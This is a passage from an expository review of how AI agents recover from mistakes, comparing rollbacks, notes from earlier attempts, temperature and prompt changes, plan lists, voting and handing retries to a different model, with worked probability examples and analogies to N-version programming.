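Some systems have no checkpoint, so an agent that makes a mistake has to repair the damage itself. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) measured how well agents do this, using 129 errors that agents had made in simulated customer service, personal apps and other software. In one, an agent turned on roaming for the wrong phone line, and the tool reported success. Twelve models took over immediately after the errors, with the damage still in place.

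Each model resumed with one of four levels of help: none, a notice that an earlier action was a mistake, the location of the mistake, or a repair plan. To recover completely, the agent had to correct the error and finish the task without causing other damage. If there was a user, the agent also had to tell them about the error.

GPT-6.1 Sol did best, recovering completely in 16% of runs without help and 27% with a repair plan. Across all twelve models, the rates were 2% and 5%. Models corrected about 2% of errors without help. Giving them the notice or the location barely changed that rate, but a plan raised it to 11%.

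These rates are low partly because some of the errors could not be repaired. Dokme and colleagues had demonstrated a fix for only 57 of the 129 errors and proved that 15 could not be undone with the available tools. In one of these 15, an agent placed an order for a share that the user had only wanted to add to a watchlist. The trading software could cancel the order but not remove it from the records. Restoring a checkpoint of the simulation would have removed it, but a real stock exchange would not allow this.

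Even when a fix existed, agents often missed it. GPT-6.1 Sol recovered from 54% of the 37 fixable errors it faced, and half of the twelve models recovered from fewer than 10% of theirs.

A separate test measured how much better agents do when they don't have to repair the damage themselves. For 18 errors, the testing software corrected the damage before the agent resumed and showed the correction in the agent's history. Ten models completed their tasks 44 percentage points more often than when they resumed with the error in place (confidence interval 30 to 60 points). This isn't quite a rollback, because the agent could still see the mistake and its correction. But the result is consistent with the 50 stuck runs in AgentRewind, where agents also did much better when they didn't have to work from a damaged state.

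In 20 of the 180 runs, the agent undid the correction at least once, so an agent can repeat a mistake even after someone else has repaired it.

### Why the studies disagree about memory

Adding notes to a rollback raised the success rate by 37 points in AgentRewind. In Rollback-Induced Reflection, notes added 7 points for DeepSeek-V3, 6 for Qwen3.8-27B and 1 for Qwen3-14B. In the bug experiment, the 9-point gain from transcripts covers only failed attempts. Spread over all first attempts by GPT-5.4 mini, the gain is about 4 points, and it may be due to chance.

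Much of the disagreement probably comes from how badly the agents did without notes. Ye and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, so a plain retry had a real chance of going differently. Zhuang and colleagues decoded greedily, so their notes supplied variation as well as information. Even a note with no useful advice might have broken some of the repetition by changing the restored context. Zhuang and colleagues didn't test such a note, so it is hard to tell how much of the 37 points came from what the agent had learned.

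The notes also differed in how much hard-to-recover information they gave the agent. In the bug experiment, even a plain retry began with the output of the failing tests, and the agent could rerun those tests at any time, so the transcript repeated much of what the agent could already see. In AgentRewind, the notes could preserve what the agent had learned from the checker about a hidden requirement, which it could otherwise recover only by submitting its work again.

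SecondChance supports this explanation, since a bare notice had almost no effect and a detailed plan had a much larger one. An experiment on a very different task also supports it. Wu and You (2026), in *Persistent Memory and Iterative Improvement in an LLM Agent for Chinese-Character Drawing*, had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs to draw 668 characters. Notes of general advice from earlier characters raised its success rate on new ones by 4.6 points. In a separate comparison on the last 250 characters, giving it the number of strokes in the character it had to draw, and their coordinates, raised the rate by 24.4 points.

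The number of retries may also matter. Each informed retry in the bug experiment followed a single failure and had only eight turns. AgentRewind had no limit on steps or rollbacks, and its notes accumulated, so the agent could rule out one approach after another. This would also let a wrong note do more harm, as happened in the cloth task.

These differences make the bug experiment the better guide for a coding agent that samples at random and can rerun its own tests. A reasonable guess for such an agent is a gain of 5 to 10 points on failed attempts, though there may be no gain at all. A larger gain is plausible when the failure revealed something the rollback would otherwise erase, such as a reviewer's objection or the result of an expensive experiment.

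## Can the same model be made to try something different?

One way to change a retry is to give the model a record of the failure. Other ways that need no record include raising the temperature, rewording the prompt, asking for several plans and rolling back to an earlier checkpoint. These changes help only if they raise the success rate θ in the states where the model fails.

### What a change has to achieve

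Suppose a change to the retry alters a state's success rate from θ to θ′. States appear among the failures in proportion to 1 − θ, so after one failure the changed retry succeeds with probability

E[(1 − θ)θ′] / (1 − s).

If θ′ equals θ, this is the chance that a plain retry succeeds. An improvement in a state where the model nearly always fails counts almost in full, and a loss in a state where it nearly always succeeds hardly counts.

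In the earlier worked example, 80% of steps were easy, with a θ of 0.95, and 20% were hard, with a θ of 0.05. Suppose a change lowers θ to 0.85 on the easy steps and raises it to 0.20 on the hard ones. Making this change on every first attempt would reduce the average success rate from 77% to 72%. It would still help on retries, because 190 of the 230 steps that fail in every 1,000 are hard ones. A retry with the change would fix 72 of the 230 (31%), while a plain retry would fix about 48 (21%).

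If the change disturbed the ordinary steps but left the hard ones at 0.05, the retry would succeed 19% of the time, slightly less often than a plain retry. This can easily happen, because an attempt can look different from the last one and still fail for the same reason.

Suppose an agent has to add up a shop's sales for April. The file gives the day first, so 03/04 means 3 April, but the agent assumes the month comes first. It writes a Python program on the first attempt, a spreadsheet formula on the second and a database query on the third. The three attempts share no code, yet each leaves out the sale of 3 April and includes the sale of 4 May. A more useful change would lead the agent to look at a row such as 25/04, where the first number cannot be a month.

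### The same idea in ordinary software

In 1988 Paul Ammann and John Knight proposed a method called data diversity for programs that would fail again on the same input. The system rewrites the input in an equivalent or nearly equivalent form and runs the same program on it. For example, a program that processes radar positions could receive the same positions shifted by less than the radar's margin of error. A small shift may avoid a fault that affects only a few unusual inputs, but rewriting the input does not help if the program's method is wrong for every version of it.

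Rx, a 2005 system by Feng Qin and colleagues, changed the program's environment instead. After a crash, it restored a recent checkpoint and reran the program with changes such as extra padding around blocks of memory or a different order of incoming messages. If the program had crashed because it wrote past the end of a block, the stray data would now land harmlessly in the padding, even though the bug remained. Rx recovered from all six bugs in its tests on four server programs, while rollback without any change could not recover the servers whose bugs occurred every time.

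Each change in Rx addressed a known type of bug. Most ways of varying an agent's retry are less precise, because nobody knows in advance what the model got wrong.

### How alike are a model's attempts?

In *SWE-Trail* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent made five separate attempts at each of 300 software issues. On average, the first attempt solved 58.4 issues (19.5%) and the second solved another 13.1. A plain retry therefore solved 5.4% of the issues that the first attempt had failed to solve, which implies a correlation ρ of about 0.72 between the outcomes of attempts at the same issue. The fifth attempt added only 3.4 issues.

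Li and colleagues also checked which files the agent changed on issues that it never solved. For each pair of attempts, they divided the number of files that both changed by the number that either changed. The average was 0.84, and 93 of the 198 issues with a score had exactly 1. The agent kept returning to the same files, but this doesn't prove that it kept making the same mistake there. On issues that all five attempts solved, one attempt typically changed 90% of the files that any of the five changed, so an agent may also return to a file because it is the right one.

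Models often give similar answers even when a question has many good ones. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 50 responses per model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They measured the responses' similarity with an embedding model, which converts texts to lists of numbers that can be compared. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's responses to the same prompt was above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. With a temperature of 2.0 and a sampling rule that excludes very unlikely tokens, 61% of pairs were still above 0.8.

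Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues compared their results with the similarity between responses to unrelated prompts, which is only about 0.11. But two responses to the same prompt typically score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, and 20–32% of such pairs score above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as that, so some repetition remains after this correction.

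Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for metaphors about time. About 80% of responses compared time to a river, but 36 other comparisons also appeared, most of them rarely. If an agent's approaches to a task are distributed like this and the right one is in the rare group, the agent will take many plain retries to find it. An agent that takes an approach 3% of the time needs 23 attempts for an even chance of trying it once. The right change could make that approach much more common, if the model can produce it at all.

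### Does training narrow the range?

A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers then train it further, often with reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt problems and raises the probability of outputs that pass a check. This could make the model's attempts more alike.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

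Both results can be true. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. Training raises its success rate to 90% on the first and lowers it to zero on the second. The average rises from 10% to 45%, but ρ rises from 0 to 0.82. With 50 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

One objection is that base models sometimes reach a correct answer by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. On that measure, a trained model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had checked for lucky guesses by hand, and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 very hard school mathematics problems that a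 base model had solved. They also point out that a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by guesswork. Lucky guesses may account for some of the base models' advantage, but probably not all of it.

The result may also differ for agents. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a small model to answer questions with a search tool, then gave it 64 attempts at each test problem. On questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, it solved 81 of 100, and the untrained model solved 77. The difference, five problems gained and one lost, could easily be chance, though Zhai and colleagues call it a substantial expansion. On mathematics problems, which were not in the training, both versions solved 84.

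How a model is trained seems to matter. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which a teacher guides the model on problems at or beyond the limit of what it can solve. This raised success both on a single attempt and within 256 attempts. *PRISM* (2026) describes a training method meant to keep several correct approaches available, and reports that it preserved variety during later reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming.

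Much of this evidence comes from small open models that are well out of date, so it is hard to say how far training reduces the variety of attempts that current agents make.

### Raising the temperature

A higher temperature is the easiest change to make, but it affects every token, including those that the model was already getting right.

Suppose a model has only two options at each point, one good and one bad. At a temperature of 1, it has a 2% chance of choosing the correct plan for a program. After choosing correctly, it must write 200 more tokens, each with a 99.9% chance of being acceptable, so an attempt succeeds 1.6% of the time. Raising the temperature to 2 makes the correct plan about six times as likely, at 12.5%. But the chance of writing all 200 tokens correctly drops from 82% to 0.2%, so only about one attempt in 4,000 succeeds. The best temperature is about 1.2, which raises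 the success rate to only 2.0%.

Real models can recover from some bad tokens, so the loss may be less severe. Still, this explains why a moderate increase in temperature can help when there are many attempts, and why a large one usually will not. Chen and colleagues' Codex results fit this pattern, since the best temperature for one model was higher with a hundred attempts than with a single attempt.

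It would be better to vary the choice of plan and then write the program at a normal temperature.

### Rewording the prompt

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of their request for a metaphor. One told the model to think of the metaphor that most models would produce and then choose a different approach. Another told it to act as a poet known for startling imagery. All five increased the variety of the responses, as measured by embeddings.

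Rewording had a less clear effect on the ideas. When a language model sorted the responses by their main idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the two strongest rewordings. The effective number of ideas, which gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The share of responses the model could not classify roughly doubled, making both comparisons less certain. Jiang and colleagues found word-for-word overlaps between responses to different paraphrases of the same prompt.

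A paraphrase may help an agent that failed because of one confusing phrase. But if the prompt leaves out a requirement, neither a faithful paraphrase nor a new ordering of the same files and messages will add it. Peng and colleagues' change to the instructions in DMAIC-Bench had a large effect on one model because it changed the content of the instructions as well as the wording.

### Asking for several plans

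Another option is to ask the model to list several distinct plans, then try them one by one. The model can see the plans it has already listed and avoid repeating them, which it cannot do across separate attempts.

Asking a model to list different plans could work much better than sampling it repeatedly. Suppose a model chooses the same wrong plan 90% of the time and each of four other plans 2.5% of the time, and only one of those four works. Three separate attempts will include the working plan about 7% of the time. A list of three different plans will include it at least half the time, if the model is equally likely to list any of the four.

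*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) tested this approach on competitive programming problems. Its method, PlanSearch, has the model write down observations about a problem, build different plans from them and turn the plans into programs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 41.4% of the problems with one attempt and 60.6% within 200 ordinary attempts. With PlanSearch, it solved 77.0% within 200. Across the models and benchmarks tested, the gain could be predicted from how much the ideas varied.

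This is the strongest evidence here that the same model can solve more problems by trying different things. However, the problems were self-contained, the model is old, and the tests could identify any correct program among the 200. An agent on a long job can rarely make so many attempts.

Verbalized sampling also asks a model for several answers at once, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces the lack of variety in models' answers partly to the human ratings used in training. In 6,874 pairs of responses with equal scores for correctness, raters tended to prefer the one with more typical wording. The paper shows that training on such ratings raises the base model's probabilities to a power γ greater than 1, at least among equally good answers, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If γ is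 2, two equally good answers with probabilities of 80% and 20% end up at 94% and 6%.

When asked for one joke, the model mostly gives the most typical one. When asked for a set of jokes, it gives a typical set, which is more varied. In creative writing, asking for a set increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. The prompt can also ask for only unlikely answers, such as those with a probability below 10%. Quality fell when the prompt asked for too many answers at once.

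Most of the benefit of verbalized sampling seems to come from asking for a list, and the stated probabilities may not matter much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers to a question. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% with the plain request and 87.2% when the same prompt also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model covered 92.4% with the plain request and 93.8% when also asked for probabilities.

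Creative writing is also an easier case than a failed agent task, because almost any new joke is acceptable. In the sales example, a model asked for three plans might produce the Python program, the spreadsheet formula and the database query, all with the same misreading of the dates. Asking for three interpretations of the task or the data would probably be more useful, though none of these studies tested that.

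Li and colleagues tried a form of this with agents. Their system searches earlier attempts at an issue for moments where a different action might help. On one issue, every failed attempt had edited the code and then kept reading without running tests. When a new attempt reached the same situation, the system sampled several possible next actions, mostly at a different temperature from usual. It briefly ran two of them from the same checkpoint, one that read further and one that ran the tests, and continued with the one that ran the tests. The agent never saw the record of earlier attempts.

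Some evidence suggests that such moments are common. Li and colleagues had two models compare a successful and a failed attempt at each of 43 issues. In 20 of the issues, both models found that the agent had reached similar situations in the two attempts and then taken different but reasonable actions. Rolling back to that point would at least give the agent another chance at the decision. But the main experiment measured how useful the new attempts were for training another model, so it doesn't show how many failed issues the method would solve.

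### Discarding answers that look wrong

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach, called MAKER. The system solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. For each move, it made separate calls to GPT-4.1 mini, giving each call only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, until one answer had three more votes than any other.

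If a correct answer with probability p competes with one wrong answer, the correct one wins with probability

p³ / [p³ + (1 − p)³].

Voting raises a success rate of 90% to 99.9%, but it lowers a success rate of 30% to 7%. It makes chance failures rarer and systematic ones more frequent, so MAKER needed every step to have a success rate above one half.

Meyerson and colleagues were therefore concerned about steps with unusually high error rates. Their system discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format and sampled another. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. A long answer was often a sign that the model was confused and repeating itself.

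Removing long answers barely changed the average error rate because they were so rare, but it helped mainly by making fewer errors coincide. If every step had the same error rate, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two of the million steps. They were both wrong on many more steps when the system accepted long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones. Discarding both kinds of answer reduced that number.

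This filter takes little compute and catches failures with visible signs, but it misses wrong answers that are short and well formatted. One step still took 18 rounds of voting. For such cases, Meyerson and colleagues suggest paraphrasing the prompt or adding noise to it, but they did not test either. The puzzle was also unusually favourable, because the prompt included a correct strategy and the model only had to carry it out.

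### Going back further

A retry can also start from an earlier checkpoint, which lets the agent remake decisions that a later checkpoint would preserve. To choose the checkpoint, Yu and colleagues have a model narrow the search to part of the run and then compare short summaries of the checkpoints there.

Rolling back too little usually hurts a retry much more than rolling back too far. Suppose an agent makes a wrong choice at step 7 and discovers the problem at step 16. If it faced the choice again, it would choose correctly 60% of the time, and it completes each of the other steps 98% of the time. A checkpoint from step 10 contains the wrong choice, so a retry from there always fails. From just before step 7, the agent gets through step 16 half the time. From the beginning, it does so 44% of the time, because it has six more steps to repeat.

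By this reasoning, an agent that is unsure where it went wrong should go back further. But going back further means redoing more good work, and on long jobs both AgentRewind and Yu and colleagues' system did better with a chosen checkpoint than with a restart. Rolling back also can't remove a cause that is in the prompt, because every checkpoint includes the prompt.

### Which part of the state to change

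A rollback can also restore most of a state and change one part of it. *Resample the Answer* (Illouz, 2026) studied which part to change in a very small neural network that solves Sudoku and similar puzzles. The network repeatedly updates two sets of numbers: an answer state that represents its current solution and a reasoning state that it uses to improve that solution. Without added randomness, a second run from the same start is identical to the first.

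The network failed to solve 141 of 1,000 hard Sudoku puzzles and 96 of 308 puzzles from a more varied set. Illouz then reran the network up to 64 times on each puzzle that the network's own check rejected, replacing one of the two states with random values at the start of each run.

| What each new run replaced | Sudoku failures solved | Other puzzle failures solved |
|---|---|---|
| Answer state | 96% | 54% |
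| Reasoning state | 85% | 27% |

The difference also appeared when the network continued from a failed run instead of starting again. With 16 continuations and no random change, it solved 74% of the Sudoku failures. Replacing the reasoning state left that figure at 74%, but replacing the answer state raised it to 89%. The network appears to rebuild most of its reasoning from the puzzle and the current answer, so a wrong answer soon leads it back to the same faulty reasoning.

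An agent's half-finished work may have a similar effect. If a faulty program or a mistaken summary remains in its files, the agent may read it and reach the same conclusion again, even with a cleared context. That would fit AgentRewind's poor result when only the context was rolled back. But a puzzle network with a few million parameters is very different from a language-model agent, so this is only a possibility to investigate.

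The experiment also measured how often added variation makes the network fail puzzles it would otherwise solve. An earlier method adds noise to the reasoning state on every puzzle, including those the network can solve without it. With one noisy run per puzzle, the overall Sudoku score rose from 85.9% to 87.7%, but the network failed 3.4% of the puzzles it had solved in the ordinary run. When Illouz retried only the puzzles that the network's check had rejected, all the puzzles solved in the ordinary run remained solved.

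## Does handing the retry to a different model help?

Retrying with a changed prompt or from an earlier checkpoint still uses the same model, with the same gaps in its skills. A different model was trained differently, so it may succeed where the first cannot. How much it helps depends on how often the two models fail on the same tasks.

### The chance that a second model succeeds

Suppose model A fails, the system rolls back, and model B makes the next attempt from the restored state. Let θ_A and θ_B be their success rates in that state, and s_A and s_B their averages over all states. From a given state, A fails and B then succeeds with probability (1 − θ_A)θ_B. Averaging this over all states and dividing by the chance that A fails gives B's chance of success after a failure by A:

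E[(1 − θ_A)θ_B] / E[1 − θ_A] = s_B − Cov(θ_A, θ_B) / (1 − s_A).

The covariance is positive if the two models tend to do well in the same states, and A's failure then lowers B's chance of success. If B is the same model as A, the covariance is the variance of θ_A, and the formula gives the success rate of a plain retry.

The table continues the earlier worked example, in which 80% of steps are ordinary and 20% are hard, and shows what happens when various models take over after A fails.

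| Second model | θ on ordinary steps | θ on A's hard steps | Average | Success after A fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A again | 0.95 | 0.05 | 77% | 21% |
| Equally strong, different weaknesses | 0.85 | 0.45 | 77% | 52% |
| Equally strong, opposite weaknesses | 0.72 | 0.97 | 77% | 93% |
| Stronger, same weaknesses | 0.99 | 0.10 | 81% | 25% |
| Weaker, different weaknesses | 0.50 | 0.30 | 46% | 33% |

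The second model's average doesn't reliably show how much it will help on a retry. The model in the last row is much weaker than A on average, but after A fails it is a better choice than A or the stronger model that shares A's weaknesses.

Subtracting the success rate of a plain retry by A from that of B splits the gain into two parts:

(s_B − s_A) + [Var(θ_A) − Cov(θ_A, θ_B)] / (1 − s_A).

The first part comes from B's higher or lower average, and the second from the difference in where the models succeed. In the second row of the table, the second part accounts for the whole 31-point gain. In the last row, the second part adds 44 points, and B's lower average subtracts 31.

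### Programs written by separate teams

Engineers of safety-critical software asked the same question decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write programs to the same specification, and the system votes on their outputs. A related design, the recovery block, is closer to a retry by a different model. It runs one program and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the result fails, it rolls back and tries a program from another team. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, describe an experiment in which a second program masked about 70% of the failures that the first would have caused.

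Early supporters hoped that programs written independently would also fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why they generally would not. Imagine all the programs that a team might write for a given specification. Each input has a difficulty, which is the share of those programs that fail on it. Two teams that never communicate each draw a program at random, so on any given input their failures are independent. Across all inputs, however, the programs tend to fail together for the same reason that plain retries do, because some inputs are harder than others. The chance that both fail is

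(mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example with five inputs and four possible programs. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time, but when one program has failed on an input, a second fails on the same input 64% of the time.

In this model, every team draws from the same pool of programs. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) let the teams use deliberately different methods, such as different programming languages, so an input may be hard for one method and easy for the other. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. When it is, two programs fail together less often than they would if they failed independently, as in the table row with opposite weaknesses.

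Negative covariance may be rare in practice. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from a large experiment with student programmers. They found a negative one only in a rather contrived experiment with planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues also point out that a method can be so unreliable that pairing it with a good one is worse than using the good one twice.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

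Knight and Leveson (1986) reported the student experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

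Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by checking whether the angle at one of the points is zero or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Programs from different universities also failed together, so shared teaching does not fully explain the shared failures.

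The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students argued that the programming process had been casual and the testing inadequate, and that a stricter method would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA group had counted identical faults in its own programs but had not tested whether the programs failed independently. Counting identical faults is not enough, because different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of two programs, can cause failures on the same input. Knight and Leveson also cited a NASA study that rejected independence for 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method closely related to UCLA's.

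The NASA result makes it hard to dispute Knight and Leveson's case that separately written programs don't fail independently. Even so, when three of their programs voted, the average failure rate fell from 0.07% to 0.004%, and they never concluded that extra versions were useless.

Their data are even more encouraging for retries. The published counts imply that when one program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same test only 1.8% of the time. That is about 26 times the average failure rate, so failures were strongly dependent. Switching programs would still have rescued about 98% of failures, because each program was reliable and most of its failures were not shared with the others. We can't assume the same rate for an agent that fails at a third of its tasks, because it is much less reliable.

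### Do today's models fail on the same tasks?

Language models have made it much cheaper to write extra versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes renewed interest in doing so. But the new versions come from a fairly small number of models, which often fail together.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, all ten models failed 44 of the 280 chains on the first attempt, and all ten completed another 46. If the models had failed independently, each at its own rate, the expected number of chains in either group would have been below one. When two models both failed a chain, they first failed at the same request 44.6% of the time, compared with an expected 5.4% if the failure positions had been independent.

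Some of these shared failures are due to faulty tests, which every model fails. But few of the requests were impossible. For 96% of the failed requests, some other model or attempt passed from a correct starting state.

Studies of question answering also find shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those with different developers and designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure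 of similarity and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Switching to another company's model does not guarantee a different model. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection.

These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't give the success rate of a retry, which depends on how often the second model is right when the first is wrong. If both are wrong, the retry has failed whether or not their answers match. Matching errors may still suggest a shared cause, but they can also arise because almost any model is likely to choose the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by using other models to estimate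 how likely each wrong answer is to be chosen.

Matching errors matter more when the models vote on an answer instead of having a verifier check it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so they often outvoted the models that were right.

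*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares switching models with asking the same one again. Fifteen small models made rough numerical estimates. The correlation between errors was 0.91 for two answers from the same model and 0.59 for answers from different models. Mixing models helped, but far less than the number of answers would suggest. By the formula for correlated attempts, 30 answers from one model are worth about 1.1 independent answers, and 30 from different models are worth about 1.65.

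### When every model fails

If a second model fails too, the system could try a third. The correlations between pairs of models are not enough to predict how well this will work.

Suppose three models each fail on half of all tasks, and every pair of them fails independently. If all three also fail independently of one another, they all fail on 12.5% of tasks. But if every task makes either exactly one model or all three fail, with the four possible combinations equally likely, each pair is still independent, yet all three fail on 25% of tasks. If instead either none or exactly two fail on each task, again with the four combinations equally likely, all three never fail on the same task.

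In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all fail on the same problem. All 67 missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between each pair of models predicted a rate of 2.3%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%, but the result suggests that nearly all models fail on some problems for a common reason.

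Chen points out that no method of choosing among the models' answers can succeed on a problem that all of them got wrong. This limit doesn't apply to retrying, because a new attempt produces a new answer. A model might still solve some of the 17 problems on a second try.

### Is it the difference or the strength?

The pairwise results in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* let us separate the two parts of the gain. GPT-6 Astra failed to complete 137 of the 280 chains on its first attempt. The table shows how many of those 137 each other model completed on its first attempt.

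| Other model | Success on all chains | GPT-6 Astra's failures completed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8% | 59 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.7% | 53 | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.8% | 45 | 33% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 41 | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46.4% | 39 | 28% |
| Kimi K3 | 45.4% | 31 | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.7% | 18 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.2% | 17 | 12% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 48.9% | 11 | 8% |

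Based on the earlier estimate from its pass@1 and pass@8, GPT-6 Astra would complete roughly 9% of these 137 chains on a plain retry. It completed 36 (26%) when given seven more attempts, while GLM-5.3-Flash completed 41 (30%) in a single attempt.

Switching the retry to GLM-5.3-Flash raised the chance of success from about 9% to 30%. The two models completed the same number of chains on their first attempts, so the gain came entirely from their failing on different chains. With Claude Opus 5.5, the gain was about 34 percentage points. By the formula above, roughly 16 of those points came from its higher average success rate and 18 from its failing on different chains.

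Switching from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.1 Sol, a model from the same company, gained nothing. The correlation between the two models' outcomes is 0.80, nearly the same as the estimated 0.83 between two attempts by GPT-6 Astra. For GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6 Astra, it is 0.41. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol are about equally strong, but Kimi K3 completed far more of the chains that GPT-6 Astra had failed. Shared training could explain why the OpenAI models' outcomes are similar, and so could the very high reasoning setting they shared.

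In some other studies, it matters less whether two models come from the same company. On a mix of benchmarks, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same company and 0.46 between models from different companies. The gap was even smaller on a harder benchmark. The study of numerical estimates found no clear difference between pairs of models from the same family and other pairs.

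The benefit of switching also depends on how systematic the first model's failures are. When GLM-5.3-Flash failed first, GPT-6 Astra completed 30% of those chains, but GLM-5.3-Flash would have completed about 22% on a plain retry. Switching therefore gained about 8 points, compared with 21 when GPT-6 Astra failed first and GLM-5.3-Flash took over.

The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, may gain nothing from handing its retries to a different model. It failed on 93 chains, and the other models each completed between 9 and 27 of them. A plain retry by Claude Opus 5.5 would complete about 20. Claude Fable 5, which completed 27, might be a slightly better choice, but with so few chains the difference could easily be chance.

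Whether a switch helps can depend on which model takes over, as the decorator request described earlier shows. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 all failed the same two hidden tests on the first attempt, while the other five models passed them. After Claude Opus 4.8 failed, handing the request to GPT-6 Astra probably would not have helped, but handing it to GLM-5.3-Flash probably would have.

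Changes smaller than switching models seem to do less to make failures differ. Cuadron and Gupta ran four of the models with three other harnesses, the software that surrounds a model and carries out its actions. None completed more chains than the original harness. In 139 of the 264 chains that failed both with the original harness and with another, the first failure came at the same request. Writing about the student programs, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) had similarly judged that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce correlated failures.

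### Switching only after a failure

Models can look more specialized than they are when one solves an issue that another fails to solve. Suppose model A solves an issue 70% of the time and model B solves it 50% of the time. If each makes one attempt and exactly one succeeds, there is a 30% chance that it was B, even though A is better at solving that issue.

*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) examines this question with coding agents. The best of seven models solved 76.8% of software issues, while 86.8% were solved by at least one of the seven. When only one of two models solved an issue, it was the weaker one 24.6% of the time. Both results fit a standard statistical model from educational testing, in which success depends on the solver's ability, the task's difficulty and how sharply the task separates strong solvers from weak ones. The 10-point gap is therefore not evidence that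 the models have different specialities.

Choosing the right model in advance is also very hard. The study's router, a program trained to read an issue and predict which model is most likely to solve it, did only 0.41 points better than always using the best model. Chen found much the same with question answering. When GPT-5 mini acted as the router, it chose the best overall model for every question.

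Switching models after a failure worked much better. Sending every failed issue to one fixed second model raised the success rate by 6.91 percentage points, and no other pair of models did better, even with hindsight. If the starting point was the best single model's 76.8%, the second model solved about 30% of the failures. The system only had to know that the first model had failed, rather than predict which model would succeed.

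A second attempt by the same model would also have solved some of the issues, so not all of the 6.91 points come from the change of model. A direct test would randomly assign each failure to be retried by either the same model or a different one. The comparison within *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* comes close, but every attempt there began at the start of a chain, so no model took over another's work.

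### Taking over from another model's checkpoint

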